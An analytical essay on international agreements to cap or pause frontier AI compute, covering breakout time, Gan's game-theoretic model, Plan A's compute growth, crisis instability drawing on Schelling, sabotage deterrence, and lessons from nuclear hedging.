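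The argument against a threshold just below the danger point is that AI speeds up its own development. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to that point takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might be harmless in itself, but there might be too little time to catch someone improving it before it became dangerous.

Gan's model can be used to put rough numbers on this. Its scale runs from automated machine-learning engineering (0%) to AI that surpasses human scientists (100%), and research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the top as at the bottom. The table applies Gan's illustrative inputs to a violator with a fixed number of chips. The last two columns show how much research compute the violator could have, as a share of what a leading developer has at the start, without breaking out in less than the minimum time.

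| Best permitted model | Time to 100% with a leading developer's compute | Compute allowed for a 2-year minimum | Compute allowed for a 3-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 months | No cut needed | 77% |
| 20% | 19 months | 60% | 27% |
| 40% | 10 months | 19% | 8% |
| 60% | 5 months | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 2 months | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Under these assumptions, a modest reduction in the strength of the permitted model lengthens breakout time as much as a very large cut in chips. Lowering the ceiling from 80% to 40% would let parties keep about 26 times as many chips with the same three-year minimum breakout time. This supports the proposal's emphasis on model strength, although it depends on Gan's assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

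As an example of this trade-off, the proposal suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. In Gan's model, doubling the chips shortens the remaining time by a factor of 1.4, so the guess is right if, with the same number of chips, reaching a dangerous level would take about 30% less time from GPT-6 than from Fable 5.0. Under the AI Futures Project's sixfold rule, it would have to take about 40% less. Nobody has measured that time for either model.

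A chip limit can also be derived from the author's forecast that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace. Stretching one year to three requires research to run three times slower. That takes a ninefold cut in compute under Gan's square-root rule, or about a fourfold cut under the sixfold rule. A developer with Google DeepMind's 1 million to 2.5 million chips could then keep about 110,000 to 610,000. For the same three years, the inverted formula gives a limit of 2,600 chips, even assuming no further progress in methods.

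The two answers differ by a factor of at least 40 because they rest on different assumptions about the remaining work. The formula assumes that one run of 10^26 FLOP would finish it, while the author's forecast assumes a long period of research. Negotiators would have to decide which assumption is closer to the truth before they could convert a minimum breakout time into a chip limit.

For biological weapons, even the stricter limit may be far too loose. Fine-tuning a strong model for one skill can take 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, which 8,000 chips could do in one to nine hours. If a permitted model needed only that much fine-tuning to give serious help, no practical limit on chips could provide two years of breakout time, and permitted models would have to be weaker.

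The author considers one year the minimum acceptable breakout time but aims for two to three years to leave a safety margin. A three-year target that yielded only one year would still be acceptable, while the same proportional error on a one-year target would leave an unacceptable four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is arbitrary and defends it partly by noting that many organizations hold their top-level meetings annually. A threefold margin also looks small, since even estimates of Iran's breakout time differed by a factor of nearly two.

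### Thresholds that can move down

Any limit based on breakout time becomes too generous when someone finds a better method. The September proposal would let the authority overseeing the pause lower the permitted level at any time. In its example, the strongest permitted model is 20% more powerful than the next one, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority would then consider ordering the strongest model destroyed. Alternatively, it could use the inverted formula to cut chip allowances by a sixth, from 8,000 to about 6,600. If someone publishes the weights of a model above the permitted level, the proposal would reduce chip allowances instead.

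MIRI designed its draft's thresholds to be adjustable too, and expected methods to improve during the one or two years before an agreement took effect. Under the draft, monitors would probably allow training runs large enough to need monitoring to use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so later discoveries could not lawfully make those runs more powerful. That restriction would not cover unmonitored chips, and an authority can adjust its limits only for methods it knows about, so a violator that secretly discovered a better method would get its full benefit.

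Lowering a limit is also harder politically than setting one, because companies and users would lose models and chips they already relied on. A reader of MIRI's explanation expected resistance to its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP because that is already a tenth of the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

The parties could avoid deadlock by making reductions automatic, on the model of the JCPOA's snapback. Chip allowances could fall by two-thirds every year, to match threefold annual progress, unless the parties agreed that progress had been slower. Any party that wanted to keep its chips would then have to convince the others. But an allowance of 8,000 chips would shrink to about 100 in four years, and a government that foresaw this might prefer to withdraw while it still had a useful number of chips.

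### Letting compute grow during a pause

Plan A does nearly the opposite, holding back new methods while letting the stock of chips grow. In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson calls the added chips "dry tinder" because an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040.

Davidson calculates both figures from two AI Futures Project estimates. The project expects the world's compute to grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold increase by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project also estimates that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster, so two tenfold increases make it 5^2 = 25 times faster and four make it 5^4 = 625 times faster.

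Small changes in the second input change the result a lot, because the calculation raises it to the fourth power. The sixfold estimate used earlier has a range of 3.5 to 8, and a square-root rule like Gan's gives 3.2. The table shows how long an explosion would last with the added chips if it would have taken a year without them.

| Speed-up per tenfold compute | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
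|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

One reader of Davidson's essay objected that some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed amount of time however many chips a project has. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the year, the explosion would last at least 37 days even in 2040, making it about 10 times faster instead of 600. That is still only about half of the JCPOA's 72 days for detection and snapback. Gan finds that growing compute also shortens the time left to respond to a secret violation while the pause still holds.

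Davidson's alternative, freezing chips and advancing through better methods, preserves breakout time only if the methods improve slowly enough. A hundredfold increase in chips over three years shortens a fixed training run as much as improving methods 4.6-fold a year. Plan A's ten-thousandfold increase over the whole decade is equivalent to improving them 2.5-fold a year. Over ten years, freezing chips would therefore preserve more breakout time than Plan A if restrictions held progress in methods to 1.5-fold a year, but less at the threefold or sixfold rates estimated for recent years. The comparison is slightly biased towards Plan A because it assumes that Plan A stops all progress in methods.

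A chip freeze might slow progress in AI methods without any further rules, because developers need compute to discover better ones. If this progress depends on compute as strongly as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a freeze would eventually halt most of it. The pause would then be safer than the one Davidson describes, but developers would have little new software to raise capabilities.

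The strongest reason for Plan A's choice is that hidden projects can copy methods but not chips. Davidson also accepts that scaling with chips is probably safer, because developers can then use models that reason in readable text instead of "neuralese". But he argues that someone will eventually have to learn to align the less readable systems, and that doing so would be safer in a world with less spare compute.

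Davidson is unsure which approach is better but leans towards starting with software because it keeps options open. If software turns out to be too risky, governments can allow new chips later, though building them would take time. If they start with chips and find that they cannot detect violations quickly, they have to destroy data centres and factories that their economies depend on. According to Astral Codex Ten, every American in Plan A's scenario receives a payment tied to the amount of compute, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033. Most voters would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the destruction.

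However, methods are even harder to reverse, because a government can dismantle a data centre at great cost but cannot make researchers forget a published algorithm. A reader of Forethought's essay made the related objection that software progress is less predictable and harder to govern, because someone might find a way to learn from far less data. Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing if developers can find methods that work only on very large clusters.

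The AI Futures Project is open to a version of Plan A that limits capabilities mainly through compute, which it says would be easier to enforce. One commenter in the online discussion of the plan prefers this version and thinks it would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

How much the added chips matter also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make the outcome worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were 10%, the chips built during the pause could create the danger the agreement was meant to avoid.

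## Crisis instability and the incentive to strike or race first

A long breakout time helps the other parties respond to a violation, but it does not guarantee that they will stay in the agreement. A government that wants a compute cap to last may still leave if it thinks a rival is about to leave and expects whoever leaves second to lose. Arms-control specialists call this crisis instability.

### Leaving an agreement one would rather keep

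The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how two countries that both prefer peace could still attack each other. Schelling (1980) compared them to an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

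The table applies Schelling's illustrative payoffs to a compute cap. It shows the payoffs for one government, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival stays | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Government stays | 1 | −0.5 |
| Government leaves | 0.5 | 0 |

A government that is sure its rival will stay under the cap does best by staying too. If it instead sees a 60% chance that the rival will leave, staying is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average, while leaving is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The government therefore leaves, even though both countries would have been better off if both had stayed.

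If leaving alone is worth h and being left behind is worth −h, a government should leave once the chance of its rival leaving exceeds 1 − h. That threshold is 50% in the table, but only 10% if h is 0.9. A very short breakout time raises h, because the first to leave may finish before anyone can respond. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson similarly argues that a project that fears a rival's secret intelligence explosion may start its own to avoid being crushed. The danger grows with the number of capable projects. If each of ten rivals independently has a 5% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one will is about 40%.

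Schelling found that mutual fear does not escalate if both sides know the risks of being attacked and both risks are too low to justify striking first, because neither then needs to worry that the other's fear will lead it to attack. But the danger can build up gradually when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A frightened government acts on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too. A compute cap would face this problem because searches for hidden data centres produce many false alarms.

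### Races to rearm

In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Schelling (2009) warned that abolishing nuclear weapons could make crises more dangerous. A country that had dismantled its weapons would still know how to build them, so describing its nuclear strength would require a schedule of how many it could produce by what date. That schedule amounts to a list of breakout times.

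Schelling expected the former nuclear powers to keep plans for rapid rearmament and for attacks on one another's nuclear facilities. If war seemed likely, each would start building because it assumed the others would. The first to finish a few weapons might use them to destroy its enemy's facilities, or threaten to do so unless the enemy stopped building. A compute cap could create a similar race to retrain frontier models.

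Alex Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that this overrates what a few nuclear weapons can do. They can destroy cities, but wars usually end when armies are defeated, so rearming first would bring a smaller advantage. In the terms used above, h would be low. Bollfrass also argued that the major powers would disarm only after their relations had improved and they had agreed on a swift conventional response to violations. The second argument is weaker for a compute cap, which hostile governments might sign because they fear AI. Whether the first applies to a cap depends on whether a short lead in AI would be decisive, which nobody knows.

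Precautions can also look like preparations to leave an agreement. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reprinted by the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling describes how the European powers of 1914 mobilised with railways and army reserves, a process that was hard and even dangerous to stop once begun. Under a compute cap, a government might rewire its data centres so that it could restart quickly if a rival cheated, but to the rival this work would look the same as the start of an open breakout.

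Schelling suggests that if disarmament broke down, the countries could agree to rebuild small arsenals together under the inspections already in place. Parties to a compute cap could likewise plan a joint, monitored return to training, so that no government had to choose between staying under the cap and racing.

### Gan's four payoffs

In the game above, a government would comply if it trusted its rival. Gan models a harder case, in which each country would gain most by advancing in secret while the other complied. One country leads the other in AI by about six months. Both can pause work on capabilities while continuing safety research.

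Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and 4 to strategic control, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race to develop AI. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe depends on how many countries race.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival never responds | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
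| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country is always better off advancing. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore race and get 1.0 each, even though both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

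Monitoring changes this because a rival that discovers the violation in time restarts its own programme, leaving the violator with only 1.0. Complying is the better choice when the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. With a discovery rate of m a month and a response window of w months, that chance is 1 − e^(−mw), as in the earlier calculations for hidden projects. If the window is 12 months, the discovery rate must be at least 3.2% a month for complying to be the better choice.

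That rate is modest, but it is twice the 1.6% suggested by the five nuclear cases in the earlier section on hidden projects. At 1.6%, the chance of discovery within 12 months is about 17%. Cheating would then be worth 2.8 on average, more than the 2.5 from complying.

Each country will also spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. That gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 0.27 per percentage point of monthly discovery rate, so the countries will pay for a discovery rate of at most 5.6% a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months for the chance of timely discovery to reach 32%.

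### Why the time to respond shrinks

The response window depends on how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant speeds,

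catch-up time / original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the speed of progress from copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research, measured when the leader stops. With a u of 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead.

A follower that starts cheating later in the pause catches up faster, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year under the square-root rule.

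| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Discovery rate needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs | Suspicion a follower can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% a month | 1.64 | 64% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% a month | 1.49 | 55% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% a month | 1.30 | 40% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% a month | 1.04 | 8% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% a month | 0.70 | None |

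After month 18.9, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the agreement, because each country could get a payoff of 1.0 by racing. The leader's visible advantage has not changed, so an observer who looked only at the two countries' models would miss the problem.

The last column applies Schelling's question to Gan's payoffs, assuming the countries buy the most monitoring they are willing to pay for. It shows how likely a follower must think the leader is to cheat before it would rather cheat too. At the start, the follower would comply despite considerable suspicion, but after 18 months it would cheat if it thought there was even an 8% chance that the leader would. The agreement may therefore become vulnerable to rumours and false alarms some time before it becomes too expensive.

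### What makes the agreement last longer

The end date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time for a planned pause of 36 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
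| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the scheduled restart. Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. Both countries would then have less reason to cheat and would be willing to pay more for monitoring. An agreement could also require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart.

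The length of the AI takeoff makes little difference to how long the agreement lasts. If a leading developer at full speed needed 36 months instead of 18 to surpass human scientists, the agreement would last until month 19.1. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, which on these assumptions would require much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

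A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with a strong research programme of its own does not. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at first, because the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 3.45.

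If the countries are also equal in capability, whichever cheats moves ahead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a violator needs as much progress for a decisive advantage as a leading developer would make in its first 12 months at full speed. If six months' worth of progress is enough, no agreement can begin. Plan A would narrow the American lead in chips and methods, and could therefore leave its parties with less time to respond.

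Unequal prospects can also make the agreement less stable. If the leader expects 55% of strategic control after a race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. The follower also expects a smaller share if both countries comply, so it values the pause less and is more tempted to cheat.

### Assumptions behind the dates

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, since there is no evidence about how much governments value survival or strategic control. The model also treats being overtaken as decisive. It assumes every discovery is true and public, so it leaves out the false alarms that worried Schelling. Even with enough monitoring, racing remains a possible outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

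Even when monitoring in the model is just enough to deter cheating, an attempt would probably succeed. A country that cheated would have a 68% chance of escaping timely discovery. Countries comply only because the 32% risk of discovery makes cheating no better than cooperation on average. A government that misjudged the odds or valued dominance more highly might cheat anyway. Reducing the chance of success at the start of the pause to 10% would require a discovery rate of 19% a month. That would cost 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country.

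Fear of AI strengthens an agreement only up to a point, because the threat to restart must also be believable. Under the main payoffs, a country that discovers cheating prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). But in the scenario from which Gan takes the model's physical inputs, racing at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The victim would therefore rather wait, and the violator would know it. Six months of safety research would reduce the danger enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement could hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing carried only a 28% risk, the threat would be credible immediately, but the pause would be worth much less and the agreement could hold for only a few days.

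### Sabotaging a rival's project

Governments that do not trust monitoring or a quick restart may consider attacking. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already deters the leading powers from building an AI that could dominate or endanger everyone else. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction and think it could work without a treaty.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and moves on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The later steps are open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, then threats against other targets. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They expect defence to be impractical, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and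 rivals could sabotage the construction.

This could support a compute cap by giving violators something to fear. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because they expect some states to break any treaty that lacks the threat of force. To prevent misunderstandings, they want rivals to make their likely responses clear in advance and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest that rivals agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

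The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness because sabotage has to come before the rival's model is finished and copied. Schelling considered nuclear deterrence stable when each side could still retaliate after being attacked, since neither then had to strike first. But if training takes 45 days, a government considering sabotage may feel forced to act on incomplete evidence. The target, knowing this, has a reason to hide its project or finish it faster.

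Critics also question whether governments would know when to attack. As described earlier, Arnold objects that a rival's progress is hard to observe. Gan, citing Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), argues that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A project that needs fewer chips, for instance, is harder to find and disable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades and hope it will encourage states to adopt verification.

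### Preventive strikes on nuclear programmes

Governments have often considered destroying a rival's nuclear programme but have seldom done it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

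Israel has been more willing to attack. In 1981 it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq then built up the enrichment programme that stayed hidden until 1991. Syria, by contrast, did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Destroying a facility may end a small programme that depends on outside help, but it can push a determined government into work that is harder to find.

The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the clearest test of how short breakout estimates affect decisions. In February 2023, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. By May 2025, the American estimate was under a week, although US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel attacked on 13 June, arguing that Iran could have a bomb within months or a year, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

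Iran had been within two weeks of a bomb's worth of material for more than two years, so the short estimate did not cause the attack by itself. Israel had also badly damaged Iran's air defences in October 2024 and weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, which made an attack less risky. The short breakout time still mattered, because a government that waited until Iran began enriching to weapons grade might have had only days to respond. Attacking earlier meant attacking during negotiations and without evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

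The strikes damaged Iran's enrichment plants but made its remaining capacity harder to estimate. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and months later inspectors still could not say where all the material was. An attack on data centres could similarly make a violator's remaining capacity harder to estimate if the violator kept copies of its models.

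### When a quick restart deters violations

The ability to rearm can also prevent a race. Schelling suggests that former nuclear powers could deter one another by letting it be known that they would promptly match any rearmament. A violator would then lose the agreement and gain no lasting advantage. Gan's results support the emphasis on speed, since the agreement lasts eight months longer when the leader can restart immediately than when it needs two months. Deterrence is one reason a government might deliberately keep the means to restart.

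The incentive to leave an agreement first depends on how much a head start is worth. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips and each needs 45 days to train a dangerous model. If one leaves the agreement and the other notices and restarts training five days later, the violator finishes five days ahead. That lead is no use if the violator needs six months to overpower its rival. But if the new model could disable the rival's data centres on its first day, five days would decide the outcome, and both countries would have reason to leave first. The compute that Plan A adds during its pause makes a short lead more likely to be decisive, because it would speed up any intelligence explosion.

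The ability to restart must also survive an attack. Schelling illustrates this with missiles that each have a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile. A country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack is safer if both sides start with more of them.

| Missiles on the defending side | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| 200 | More than 200 |
| 400 | More than 800 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 |

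Larger equal stocks also make cheating less rewarding. If two countries each had 8,000 chips and one hid another 10,000, it would have more than twice as many as its rival. If each had a million, the same hidden chips would add only 1%. Negotiators face a trade-off because deep cuts lengthen the breakout time from declared chips but make a small covert stock more valuable.

Physical measures can ease the pressure in a crisis even if they slow both sides equally. If inspectors have removed the fast network equipment, a violator might need four months to replace it. A rival that noticed within a week could start replacing its own and finish about a week after the violator. Both governments would then have months to negotiate a return to the agreement, and neither would have to decide within days whether to attack. This works only if both countries begin with similar networks and supplies, since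 a country that had secretly stored the missing equipment could start training while its rival was still waiting for replacements.

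## Keeping the ability to break out: hedging by states inside an agreement

A government that obeys a compute cap may still want to be able to leave it quickly, because it fears a rival will cheat or hopes that its ability to restart quickly will deter cheating. Arms-control specialists call this hedging. A cap allows a good deal of hedging, since the chips, buildings and staff that serve ordinary AI users could also support a return to frontier training.

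### Between compliance and violation

In the 1960s, analysts predicted that dozens of countries would build nuclear weapons. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), asks why most never did. Part of the answer is that many governments stopped somewhere between pursuing a bomb and giving up the option, a strategy Levite named nuclear hedging. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes hedgers as states that have not decided to build a bomb but develop nuclear technology to shorten their path to one in case their security worsens. Researchers call the underlying technical ability "latency".

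Hedging differs from secret violation because each step is lawful and often visible, though the two can overlap. The Washington Institute describes "creep-out", in which a state gradually increases production at inspected sites until it has the option of breaking out. Under a compute cap, a government could do the same by adding a spare data hall one year and faster cables the next.

Hedging is hard to distinguish from ordinary civilian capacity. In New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, Christopher Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, separates a deliberate reserve of weapons-building capacity from one that is a by-product of civilian technology. The equipment may be identical in both cases, so an inspector has to infer the purpose. Levite (2019) warns in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that analysts have often seen an intention to build weapons in nuclear activity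 undertaken for other reasons. Monitors of a compute cap could make the same mistake about a company that has unused capacity because it expected more customers.

### What nuclear hedging has achieved

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, but only ten of them built any.

Japan is the standard example of a hedger. It has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts inspections, but in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it could make a crude bomb within a year. Other estimates range from under six months to two years. One former Japanese defence minister called this ability "a tacit nuclear deterrent". Nobody has attacked Japan, but the hedge cannot be the only reason, because the United States has also promised to defend it.

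Iran's experience was worse. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that attacking Iran would be foolhardy once it had mastered nuclear fuel production. Israel and the United States attacked anyway in June 2025, and Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) refers to further attacks in 2026.

South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Lodgaard notes in a review of Fuhrmann's book. It also closed its enrichment plants, but it kept much of its highly enriched uranium under international inspection. Even a country that disarmed therefore kept the product of some of the hardest work needed for a new bomb.

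Statistical studies disagree about whether latency deters attacks. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that latent states were less likely to be targets in military disputes. Two years later, Mehta and Whitlark used a different research design and found no such protection. In their data, latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes themselves.

Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), suggests that both studies mixed programmes that were racing for a bomb with programmes that were not. It describes a database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test compares the United Nations votes of pairs of rival states, from 1946 to 2010, before and after one of them gained the ability to make bomb material. The rivals' foreign policies became 8–12% more similar over at least the next six years if that state was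 not racing for a bomb, and 10–32% less similar if it was. States that showed restraint also had fewer international crises, while racing for a bomb led to arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

UN votes measure influence only indirectly. A government may also show restraint because relations with its rival are already improving, and statistical matching can only partly correct for this. The results still make it doubtful that capability protects a state whose rivals distrust its intentions, as Israel distrusted Iran's.

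Rivals can also overlook a state's ability to break out if the state isn't acting on it. Fuhrmann thinks that in the early 1980s Belgium could have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina. Only Argentina, which was working on bomb material, caused alarm. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. A monitoring body that relied on visible activity could likewise miss a party with a short breakout time.

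### Reserves that a cap may leave lawful

The MIRI draft would let countries keep running existing models on monitored chips, and Plan A would allow much more. To tell hedging from normal use, inspectors could ask whether a preparation has any permitted purpose. Enriched uranium, for example, can fuel a power station, but a test site for nuclear bombs has no civilian use. The table applies this test to AI. Its entries are only suggestions, because no agreement has defined the signs of hedging.

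| Lawful capacity | Normal use | Possible sign of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for running models | Numbers follow customer demand, with a margin for busy periods | Many chips stay idle, or have faster connections than the service needs |
| Spare power and buildings | Space fills up according to a construction plan | Cooled, powered halls stand empty for years |
| Chip factories | Output replaces failed chips or serves other industries | A government pays to keep AI chip lines ready without orders |
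| Reserve teams | Engineers maintain services and train small models | Staff rehearse very large runs and update old training data |
| Unused methods | Researchers study them in small experiments | Engineers turn a forbidden method into software for large clusters |
| Safety research | Experiments address a stated safety question | Projects keep producing stronger models, or use far more compute than the question requires |

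Idle chips are the hardest to judge because a business's normal spare capacity can be large enough for a breakout. A company with a million chips might keep 10% of them free for busy periods. After a week of preparation, those 100,000 chips could train a 10^26 FLOP model in about 38 days, given a fast network and a finished design. The network is therefore a better sign of hedging than the number of spare chips.

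Safety research done during a pause could also preserve a developer's ability to break out. In Gan's main example, a leading developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 5% for safety. Moving all the capability compute to safety would increase the compute for safety elevenfold. The company would keep its experienced staff and large clusters in regular use, so it could quickly return to capability research. Some safety techniques also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's wishes, helped turn text predictors into popular assistants. Banning large safety projects would remove this reserve of staff and clusters, but it would also defeat much of the pause's purpose.

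### How hedging spreads

Suppose countries A and B each have 100,000 chips, and inspectors have removed their fast network equipment. Each needs 120 days to rewire its site and then 38 days to train a model. If one starts, the other notices after ten days and starts too. Now suppose A buys spare network equipment, which no rule forbids, and cuts its rewiring time to 30 days.

| Stage | A's breakout time | B's breakout time | A's lead if it leaves first |
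|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hedges | 158 days | 158 days | 10 days |
| A stores spare equipment | 68 days | 158 days | 100 days |
| B does the same | 68 days | 68 days | 10 days |
| A installs the equipment, leaving a week's work | 45 days | 68 days | 33 days |
| B does the same | 45 days | 45 days | 10 days |

A may have bought the equipment purely as insurance. If B left first, A could start ten days later and still finish 80 days ahead. But B cannot observe A's motives and could now finish 100 days behind if A left first, so it copies A. By the last row, leaving first gives either country the same ten-day lead as at the beginning, but both breakout times have fallen from 158 days to 45. That is too short for the JCPOA's 72 days of detection and snapback, which would have fitted within the original breakout time.

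Nuclear history is more encouraging than this example, since most latent states never built a bomb. Fuhrmann also finds that restrained latency can discourage a rival from arming, because the rival expects the latent state to arm in response. In 1961, for instance, Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would get nuclear weapons at any cost if Israel built them, but Israel built them anyway and Egypt never did.

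However, Levite attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to American efforts to discourage weapons programmes. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (Ford, 2024) adds that both superpowers could press their allies not to arm during the Cold War. Under a compute cap, the United States and China would themselves have the largest reserves, and no stronger power could restrain them.

Discovered violations could make other parties more likely to go beyond hedging. Kaplow analysed nuclear programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations recently. The number of potential hedgers may also grow. Forethought points out that under Plan A, more and more companies and countries would gather enough compute and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion during the 2030s.

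### The case for permitted reserves

Some disarmament advocates wanted countries to keep the ability to rearm. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but remain able to rebuild them. An attacker would still expect delayed nuclear retaliation, while the risk of accidental nuclear war would fall. Mazarr took up the idea in *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (1995), and in 1997 judged that it had enormous potential but was too undeveloped for a final verdict.

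An older version appears in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. As Ford recounts, the report accepted that an international authority could not stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own territory. Its safeguard was that other countries would have similar plants, so a seizure need not put those countries at a disadvantage.

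Reserves could help a compute cap in the same way. A government that can restart quickly risks less by joining, because it will not be helpless if the agreement fails. A credible threat to restart can also deter violations, as in Gan's model.

Critics reply that reserves give an advantage to whoever restarts first, which was also Schelling's worry about rearmament. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called a race to rearm a "mobilization war". Ford warns in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* (New Paradigms Forum) that countries would compete over how fast they could rebuild weapons instead of over the weapons themselves.

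This objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that rebuilds a bomb months after an attack can still use it to punish the attacker, but one that restarts AI training can punish a violator only if it finishes a model before the violator's model gives the violator control. Reserves are therefore most useful if a short lead in AI is not decisive.

*Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016) examines when states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that others might. In the example above, a country gains little by leaving first whenever both countries need the same time to restart, even if that time is 158 days. An agreement could therefore allow equal reserves that are slow to restart, though the United States and China would find it hard to keep theirs equal.

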